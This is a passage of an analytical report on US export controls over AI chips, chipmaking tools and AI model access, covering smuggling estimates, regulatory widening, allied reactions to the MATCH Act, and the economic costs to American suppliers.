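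"Licensing" fits less well beyond that small group. Developers can release weaker models and open-weight models without asking the federal government, and a company that ignores the August framework breaks no law. A licence would also give a developer documented permission to proceed, which it now lacks. Commerce can still restrict a model the day after a successful review.

The best evidence for the administration's position would be a case where a developer skipped the review, released a covered model and heard nothing from Commerce. But outsiders might not notice such a case, because the government does not publish which models are covered or which developers have taken part.

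## Why do narrow controls tend to widen?

A narrow control doesn't cover close substitutes. After BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, Chinese developers could still buy slightly weaker chips, rent the restricted ones abroad or buy them from smugglers, and each option gave officials a reason to extend the rules. Political shocks, legal precedents and foreign retaliation have also changed the controls, though retaliation has mostly led the United States to loosen them.

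### Smuggling

A rule that closes a legal route can increase smuggling, which then becomes an argument for the next rule. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that big operations were moving H100s by early 2024. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, so few had a reason to pay a smuggler for an H100. Much the same happened in 2025, when smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the three months or so after the United States restricted the H20, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Black-market demand seemed to fall once Washington allowed the H20 again.

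Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and three times what China got from all its H20 imports before the ban.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that might be wrong and increased it for smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling investigators detect, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10 and 80 percent. For every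 100,000 smuggled chips that investigators know about, the true total would be 125,000 if they detect 80 percent and a million if they detect 10 percent.

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the known chips. In one, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with scheming to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. One associate, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about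 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and no court has established where the rest went.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, partly by counting 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk both borrowed from the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. That gap of more than $3 billion is hard to dismiss, although customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons and many servers contain no restricted chips.

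C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced much smaller quantities: 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. Most of those buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. These records are little help in estimating the total, but they identify some of the final users.

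Shell companies appear in most of the prosecutions listed in a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Four defendants allegedly exported chips through a Tampa property company, Janford Realtor. Singapore charged three people over servers whose supposed user was a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In a Texas-based investigation, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters. Allen describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

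The evidence shows that AI chips have been diverted. Nvidia's Jensen Huang long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler answered, "It's a fact", as Quartz reported. Smuggling was already illegal, so officials could have responded just by adding inspectors. They did increase enforcement, but they also added licence requirements for 43 countries in 2023 and five others in 2026. Those requirements affect every honest buyer in these countries.

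### Staying under a limit, or going around it

Legal avoidance leads to new rules more directly than illegal evasion does, because prosecutors can do nothing about it. Nvidia's A800 and H20 chips are the best-known examples, and BIS openly rewrote its thresholds because of the A800.

The rules for chip factories have gone through the same cycle. The Chinese designer Sophgo ordered nearly three million chips from TSMC as if they were its own, and they ended up in Huawei's AI processors. Under the January 2025 rule that followed, an unapproved Chinese designer could still order a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one with somewhat more if it had no high-bandwidth memory. The House committee warned that designers could stay below those limits and still exceed U.S. performance limits. BIS removed some of the exceptions in November 2026.

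Officials took much longer to address chip rentals abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The House committee cites later reports that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in Southeast Asia and that ByteDance was arranging to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. That is more than a hundred times the amount that now requires a licence. BIS had asked for comments on this gap in October 2023 but took three years to close it.

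Chipmaking offers the clearest case of a company reaching a restricted capability by another method. The 2022 rule was meant to stop Chinese factories from making processors more advanced than the 14- and 16-nanometre generations. In September 2023 Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. SMIC could not buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced factories use to print such fine details, so it used multipatterning on older deep ultraviolet machines. The method was already known, since TSMC had used it for its early 7-nanometre chips, as CSIS points out.

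Making large AI chips this way is expensive because every extra step can introduce defects. The House committee cites an estimate that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Chinese factories could buy plenty of the older machines. China's share of Dutch toolmaker ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, and factories have since improved some of these machines with second-hand parts. BIS restricted more equipment of this kind in December 2024, and the committee now wants a ban on servicing it in advanced factories.

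By contrast, the restriction on EUV machines has held since 2019, when the Dutch government stopped their sale to China at American urging. ASML is the only company that makes them, so Chinese factories cannot buy them elsewhere. China still cannot produce 5-nanometre chips at scale. This suggests that controls widen less when the buyer has no close substitute, although SMIC's success with older machines shows that substitutes are hard to predict.

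### Shocks, precedents and retaliation

A shock can turn an old proposal into a rule. The House had voted to control rented computing power ten months before the Megaspeed scandal, and BIS acted within a week of Huang's resignation. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was also a shock, but no new export rule followed for four months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as at a crossroads. No American licence can recall a Chinese model that anyone can download. A shock therefore seems to widen controls mainly when officials already have a tool they can use.

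Officials also reuse legal instruments. After BIS adapted the foreign direct product rule for Huawei in 2020, it issued new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last of them for AI models. CSIS finds a similar precedent in October 2023, when BIS claimed authority over some foreign lithography machines with any American content. A year later, BIS applied comparable reasoning to machines containing a single chip. Reuse does not prove that the first use caused the second, since officials would have looked for some legal basis anyway. But the is-informed letter to Anthropic is suggestive, because its legal basis fitted so poorly that familiarity and speed probably explain the choice of instrument better than the law does.

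China retaliated against American rules by widening its controls on gallium and rare earths, and the United States then suspended its subsidiaries rule. The total amount of trade under control can therefore rise even when the United States loosens its own restrictions.

### The changes side by side

| Change | Main trigger | Dimension | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom cuts, 1990–91 | Weaker Soviet threat | Items | Looser |
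| Computer thresholds, 1994–2002 | Faster ordinary computers | Items | Looser |
| Satellites, 1999 | Shock over Chinese launches | Legal form | Wider; partly reversed in 2014 |
| Encryption, 2000 | Foreign substitutes | Legal form | Looser |
| Huawei's foreign-made chips, 2020 | Another route | Items | Wider |
| First general chip rule, October 2022 | New goal of the largest possible lead | Items, recipients | Wider |
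| Revised chip rule, October 2023 | Redesign; fear of diversion | Items, destinations, recipients | Wider |
| Memory and tools, December 2024 | Other routes | Items, recipients | Wider |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Fear of diversion | Items, destinations | Wider; dropped in May 2025 |
| Chip-factory rule, January 2025 | Evasion | Items | Wider |
| H20 licence, April 2025 | Redesign | Items | Wider; reversed in July 2025 |
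| Subsidiaries rule, September 2025 | Evasion | Recipients | Wider; suspended in November 2025 |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Trade and sales | Legal form | Looser |
| Anthropic letter, June 2026 | Shock | Activities, legal form | Wider; lifted after 18 days |
| Rented computing power, November 2026 | Another route; shock | Activities, destinations | Wider |

Six of these changes since January 2025 widened the controls, and the government dropped, reversed or suspended four of them within about four months. It did nothing comparable to the major chip rules between 2020 and 2024. The pressures to widen controls remain, but recent expansions have been much less durable.

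The table is biased towards widening because it contains famous cases. Law firms write alerts about new restrictions because their clients might break them, but they have no such reason to write about rules that are quietly dropped. Obscure controls, such as those on gravity meters, also get little coverage. Some quiet loosening happens even in this field. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on track to be the fewest in a decade (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Controls also widen quietly, because a fixed performance threshold covers more chips each year.

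The cases show that these mechanisms exist, since BIS itself often named the trigger, but not how often narrow controls widen. Measuring that would require tracking every entry on the control list for decades, including the uneventful ones. Since all the cases after 2020 involve the US-China rivalry, they may reflect China policy more than export controls in general.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

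Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese developers. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it wrote that the model trailed the best ones by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro, the larger version, to most customers.

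CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, measured a larger gap of about eight months. It used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that this formula fits the results as closely as possible:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro was nearly as good as the newest American model on mathematics, but on a private programming test it scored 44 percent against 78 percent.

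On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap looked like two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained for. CAISI is part of the department that runs the controls, but outside researchers at Epoch AI got a similar result. They found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

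Kimi K3 then came close to the best models on general benchmarks. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, declared that China had caught up. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could shrink to weeks. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest models at cyber tasks, the skill that worried governments most.

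Even a stable gap would not show what the controls had achieved. The researcher Kyle Chan testified in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups have less computing power than American companies because of export controls, weaker domestic chips and much less capital. The start-ups compensate with efficient designs such as mixture of experts. Without the controls, China might have caught up, or it might have stayed about seven months behind for lack of money.

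The events of November 2026 come closer to a test because access changed suddenly. Moonshot expects its major releases to come at least 12 months apart, instead of six, if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to GLM-5.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might end up nine months behind. These are mostly forecasts, and American developers were blocking distillation at the same time, so the effect of the chip rule alone is unclear. But if Moonshot is right about its dependence on rented chips, the controls in force when it built K3 had a very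 large gap.

On this evidence, the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. They have more clearly limited how many customers those developers can serve than how good their models are. The limit on customers matters less for open-weight models, since a foreign company can run them on its own chips. Michael Horowitz, one of the Council on Foreign Relations fellows who assessed V4, argues that Washington focuses too much on the best model. He thinks widespread adoption will matter more, and Chinese models are cheap and already have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

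### Fix the gaps or give up?

Supporters of wider controls blame the gaps on officials who left them open. Feith testified on 11 June 2026, the day before the letter to Anthropic. He argued that computing power is the decisive input in AI and the one where China is weakest. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 or 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. He wanted Congress to control rented chips, require anti-smuggling features in chips, and press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more tools.

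The House committee goes further and directly blames the "small yard, high fence" approach, because restrictions on particular factories let equipment into China that officials could not track afterwards. It wants countrywide bans on the tools China cannot make for itself. It also supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would tie the chips China may import to what its own industry can produce in quantity, so the controls could loosen automatically as Chinese chips improved. The committee would also make unauthorised distillation a category of controlled technology transfer, which would extend export control from chips to the answers of AI models.

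*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes the same history as a failure. It argues that each round of rules disrupted the chip industry and provoked China, while DeepSeek still produced advanced models. It also disputes the military justification, because the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The company trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed, so V3 shows that the threshold was badly set but offers little evidence of what a better one would have done. The point about civilian companies is partly fair, but Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military bought Super Micro servers. The American Action Forum takes the middle position that controls can slow China but not stop it, as CoCom slowed the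 Soviet bloc.

Both sides make arguments that almost no evidence could refute. Feith treats smuggling as a sign of "a policy that is biting", but he probably would not have called the policy a failure if there had been no smuggling. Critics treat every new rule as an admission that the last one failed, but a rule can need revision and still work, just as tax authorities still collect taxes while closing loopholes every year.

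Black-market prices are more informative. In the two cases where Epoch AI gives both prices, Chinese buyers paid about 28 percent and 106 percent more than the manufacturer's price. If those cases are typical, the controls work like a heavy tax on smuggled chips. A rich company such as ByteDance could afford that for a few thousand chips, but a start-up might not be able to. Neither could easily smuggle the hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest American developers use.

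## How do allies speed up or limit the spread of controls?

American companies account for less than half of the value added in chipmaking tools, so American controls on these tools work well only if other governments copy them or the United States can impose them on foreign companies. The United States has tried both since 2022. Many of those other governments also buy American chips and AI models, so they have had to decide how much to rely on a supplier that can cut them off.

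### Why one country's control leaks

Suppose two allied countries each sell China $10 billion worth of similar machines a year. If only the first bans these sales, Chinese factories might move $6 billion of their orders to the second. The first country then loses $10 billion in sales, while China loses only $4 billion worth of machines. Joining the ban would now cost the second country $16 billion in sales instead of $10 billion. Both governments may want China to have fewer machines, but each does best if only the other bans sales.

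CSIS reports that Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who issued the December 2024 rules, said she had to make "damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". Companies in the country that acts first also have a commercial reason to want allies to adopt similar controls. In Senate Democrats' announcement of a 2026 bill on chipmaking tools, supporters complained that American restrictions were stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". Domestic companies hurt by a control may therefore support widening it if the wider version hurts their foreign competitors.

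When only one country restricts a product, buyers can turn to suppliers elsewhere unless the product has no substitute, as with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Companies in several countries compete to sell tools that etch, clean or coat silicon. The United States also has no major maker of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, so it needed help from the Netherlands and Japan.

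### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

The American rule of October 2022 almost immediately stopped US toolmakers from supplying China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could mostly continue. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but did not publish its terms.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with a licence requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, which print chips by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Dutch rule also covered some tools for coating silicon. Neither government named China in its rule, though both clearly had China in mind.

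The allies therefore acted nine to eleven months after the United States, and the Dutch government let ASML ship some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023. Chinese factories used the time to stock up, which partly explains why China's share of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose so steeply.

The Dutch rule left out older immersion machines, although skilled chipmakers can use them to make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over shipments of two of these models to advanced Chinese factories because the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for both models, so ASML would apply in The Hague instead of Washington. An ally may widen its controls partly to regain licensing decisions that the United States has taken over.

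Servicing was another gap. The 2022 rule barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could generally keep maintaining machines there.

### Pressure through American technology

The December 2024 rules gave allies a choice between adopting equivalent controls and coming under American ones. Toolmakers were exempt from the new foreign direct product rules if they exported from a country that controlled the same items and reviewed licences in the same way. Japan and the Netherlands qualified. The exemption did not cover their companies' sales from factories elsewhere, so Tokyo Electron could not avoid the rules by shipping from Malaysia. According to CSIS, this limit also helped the allies by giving companies less reason to move abroad in search of looser rules. Earlier that year, ASML had threatened to move some of its business out of the Netherlands.

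South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel did not get the exemption. American officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea a reason to join the Dutch and Japanese. But CSIS suggests that South Korea might prefer to remain under the American rule, because China would have less reason to punish it for a restriction Washington imposed. An ally in that position still helps enforce the American control without adopting its own.

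The rules left some immersion machines available. In April 2026, Digital Today reported that China was still buying such machines, mostly from ASML, with some from Japan's Nikon.

### The MATCH Act

The Trump administration did not substantively update the tool controls after December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, so Congress began writing its own. The original MATCH Act of April 2026, described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, would have banned sales of all deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China and named five Chinese companies in the law itself. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would have extended the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

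American and foreign manufacturers objected to the MATCH Act, and one expert called it a "runaway train", according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a narrower version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*).

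In July lawmakers moved the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill with two other chip measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so this made the Act much harder to stop. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that his main priority was to get it out of the bill (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026).

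Sjoerdsma also said that if the bill passed, he would ask the administration not to enforce it. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The administration may be receptive, since the White House described the bill as Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official quoted in Yeh (2026), *US Congress Pushes MATCH Act to Expand Chip Equipment Ban*. But the bill would require Commerce to act against allies that do not comply, so the administration could not grant the request as easily as it suspended its own subsidiaries rule.

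The Dutch campaign against the US MATCH Act spread quickly. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" beside France's president, Emmanuel Macron, in Paris (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should negotiate export controls instead of imposing them on one another. The European Commission and several large member states backed the Dutch, and the EU was considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes as unusual.

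On 8 December 2026 the Armed Services committees' leaders released a negotiated defence bill that still contained the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said this version was softer than the original but would still stop exports of several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would also press allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act the next day (Boero (2026), *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*), and trade minister Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby against it in Washington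 (Darroch (2026), *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

The House could vote within days, but the bill is not yet law. If the final text keeps the 150-day period and Trump signs it in late December, allies will have until about late May 2027. Pressure from allies and industry has so far narrowed the bill but not stopped it, and it is hard to tell how much each group contributed.

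### When friendly countries are the destination

Governments object sooner when a control limits what they can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 10 EU members in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, in the middle one. This division was awkward for a single market in which companies expect to move goods freely. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said that EU purchases of American AI chips were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

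The Trump administration publicly cited these complaints as one of its reasons for dropping the rule. They were probably not decisive, since American chip companies also opposed the rule and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's policy.

The November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil puts those countries in a weaker position than the Netherlands. BIS cited a risk of diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the agency gave no country-by-country evidence. Two of the five had already cooperated with the United States. Malaysia has required permits to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, and Singapore has prosecuted suspected smugglers and inspected Megaspeed's sites with American agents.

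In December 2024, countries with equivalent controls on tools earned an exemption for their companies. The November chip rule instead gives its main exemption to companies with American headquarters or parents. This does little to reward governments that control their own exports, and it could make their cooperation harder to get next time.

Malaysia also has a reason to keep a Chinese option. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei chips, then withdrew the remarks a day later. Techkoll reported in a December 2026 headline that Malaysia was building two separate sovereign AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, which would mean it is adding a second supplier while keeping the first.

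### Access to models after June 2026

The June order also cut off allied governments and companies, and the partial reopening two weeks later restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argued that allies had learned the United States could withdraw AI access unilaterally and immediately. James Lewis, also at CEPA, claimed that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. He thought most would choose Chinese open-weight models, because no country can suddenly ban their use. He gave no figures for how many customers had switched.

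Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate guarantees like those that governments seek for energy supplies. A guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. The closest existing arrangement is the United Arab Emirates' AI partnership with the United States. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The partnership mainly covers data centres and chips, and it does not clearly protect anyone from another letter like the one to Anthropic.

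A guarantee would also be hard to believe, because a president who thinks a model is dangerous will not want to wait to consult 30 allies, and Commerce can issue a letter in an afternoon. An exception for named hospitals, power companies and cyber agencies would be more credible than a general promise, because officials could approve those users beforehand.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory in 2019 that helps explain both the American pressure and the allied response. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. Banks around the world send payment instructions through one messaging system, SWIFT, for this reason. A state with legal power over a hub can use it in two ways:

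- **Panopticon effect.** The state watches what passes through the hub, as American officials did with payment records after the attacks of September 2001.
- **Chokepoint effect.** The state shuts others out, as happened when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

Under the theory, the state also needs laws and agencies that can direct the companies running the hub. Without them, a country may host an important company and still be unable to use it against others.

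Woodward and Rogoyski treat the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. The chokepoint here is a handful of AI models and the cloud services that carry them. American chip policy also has a panopticon effect, because H200 exporters must supply lists of remote users, which help BIS see who is renting the chips.

Lithography is more complicated because its central supplier, ASML, is Dutch but depends on American technology. The light sources for ASML's best machines come from its subsidiary in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the company. But American chipmakers such as Intel and Micron also need ASML's machines. If Brussels retaliated against the MATCH Act by delaying those machines, it would hurt American chip production, but also ASML's sales and Europe's own supply of chips.

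Woodward and Rogoyski use the theory to predict that "coercion invites exit" and that repeated coercion speeds up the exit. Their main precedent is Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS.

### Which kinds of AI sovereignty are feasible?

A government that wants to leave needs an alternative, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to training the most advanced models independently. The cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, it would rise about 43-fold in three years, while an AI budget that doubled every year would rise only eightfold. They note that the growth may be slowing, but keeping up would still require new spending every year.

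Falling costs help a government that will accept an older model. A country can afford to build last year's model, but its opponents may already have something better. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore separate training from other kinds of control that smaller countries can buy:

| Form of sovereignty | What the country controls | Rough cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic data centres with open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another country cuts off access |
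| Data and governance | Training and operational data, and the legal power to audit systems | Modest; mostly legal work | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market ignores small languages |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge or use a model |

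The figure for running models is plausible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the equipment for one copy of K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A hundred copies would cost roughly $200 million to $300 million and could serve important government offices, though probably not a whole economy.

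Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. But the country's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 130 to 180. Britain can test models and run capable ones at home, but its spending cannot guarantee that American companies will keep supplying their best models.

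The weakest part of this plan is its dependence on open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese. China's October 2026 draft would give Beijing a procedure for stopping future releases. Washington was also reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and regularly test whether important services can switch to them. A stored copy will keep working after a ban, but it will gradually fall behind newer models.

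### Have allies moved away?

So far, governments have mostly added alternatives while staying with American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index from CNAS have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, HUMAIN, plans data centres that would draw 2,200 megawatts, and it has accepted American rules on the technology. Such projects can leave a country dependent on American chips instead of American cloud services.

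The EU's plan is larger but has the same limit. When Woodward and Rogoyski wrote, it included four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, or at most about 500,000 in total. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 at one site, Colossus 2. Europe would also import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's.

These investments are poor evidence of a reaction to June 2026, because most of them began earlier. The UAE has been spending heavily since 2024, Britain published its action plan in January 2025, and the EU announced its programme the next month. Galileo took 17 years from proposal to service, so six months is also too short to reject the prediction that coercion leads to exit. But the prediction needs a time limit, because without one any lack of movement could be explained as a delay.

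The record on chipmaking tools is longer and suggests that allies will stay within the American system of controls. The Netherlands objected to American pressure in 2023 but adopted its own controls that year and tightened them several times, as Stan notes. ASML would find it much harder to design out American parts than the European satellite makers that did so after 1999. To escape the December 2024 rules, it would have to replace its light sources and find chips made in a factory that uses no American tools. The companies with the strongest reason to build such factories are in China.

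## What do the controls cost, and do the costs lead governments to relax them?

American companies have lost sales, staff and market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls, and economists have measured some of these losses well. Nvidia's losses are harder to separate from the effects of China's own decisions, and few figures exist for the June 2026 order on AI models. Even large losses have seldom led governments to relax a control.

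### Suppliers of listed companies

The most careful estimate of the costs covers controls on named buyers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, compares American companies that supplied Chinese organisations on the Entity List or two similar BIS lists with other American companies that exported to China. The comparison companies were of similar size and in the same industry but had no listed customers.

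For share prices, they first worked out how each of 156 suppliers' shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppliers' cumulative abnormal return averaged −2.5 percent from 10 days before a customer's listing to 20 days after it. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them. These figures imply that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so a few very large firms probably account for much of the total loss.

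Share prices reflect the losses investors expect, but the suppliers' actual results also worsened. In the three years after a listing, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 7.1 percent relative to similar companies. Operating profit dropped by a quarter of its average level, and banks lent them less. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly change. The fall in revenue is steep for companies that had, on average, only 9.4 percent of their customers in China. Either those customers were unusually big buyers, or another problem the suppliers shared contributed to the measured fall.

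The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods to listed ones. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of those relationships than comparable companies did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. They did not find replacements in the United States or allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their existing suppliers from other countries earned more.

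The share-price data end in 2022, so the study provides little evidence about the general chip rules. It also excludes 16 of 145 listings from its yearly comparisons because a later listing of the same customer hurt the supplier's shares more. This selection could exaggerate the losses, though the results were similar, if noisier, when all the listings were included.

Companies can also lose permitted business in other markets. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examined the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American companies later exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The paper also found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

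### Toolmakers that sold more

American toolmakers' sales to China grew as the controls on them tightened. The combined revenue of the three largest, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (Gregory Allen, November 2024).

Allen attributes these sales to Chinese factories stockpiling machines before the next round of rules. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still struggling to "digest" the machines they had. The sales figures may therefore not show a loss that comes later, since a factory that buys three years' worth of machines in one year will not need many more for a while.

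Some production also moved out of the United States. Some earlier controls applied only to machines shipped from the United States, so the three companies kept their revenue by supplying China from places such as Singapore and Malaysia. In 2016 their Chinese sales were worth about 1.1 times all American exports of such machines to China, and by 2024 they were worth 3.1 times as much.

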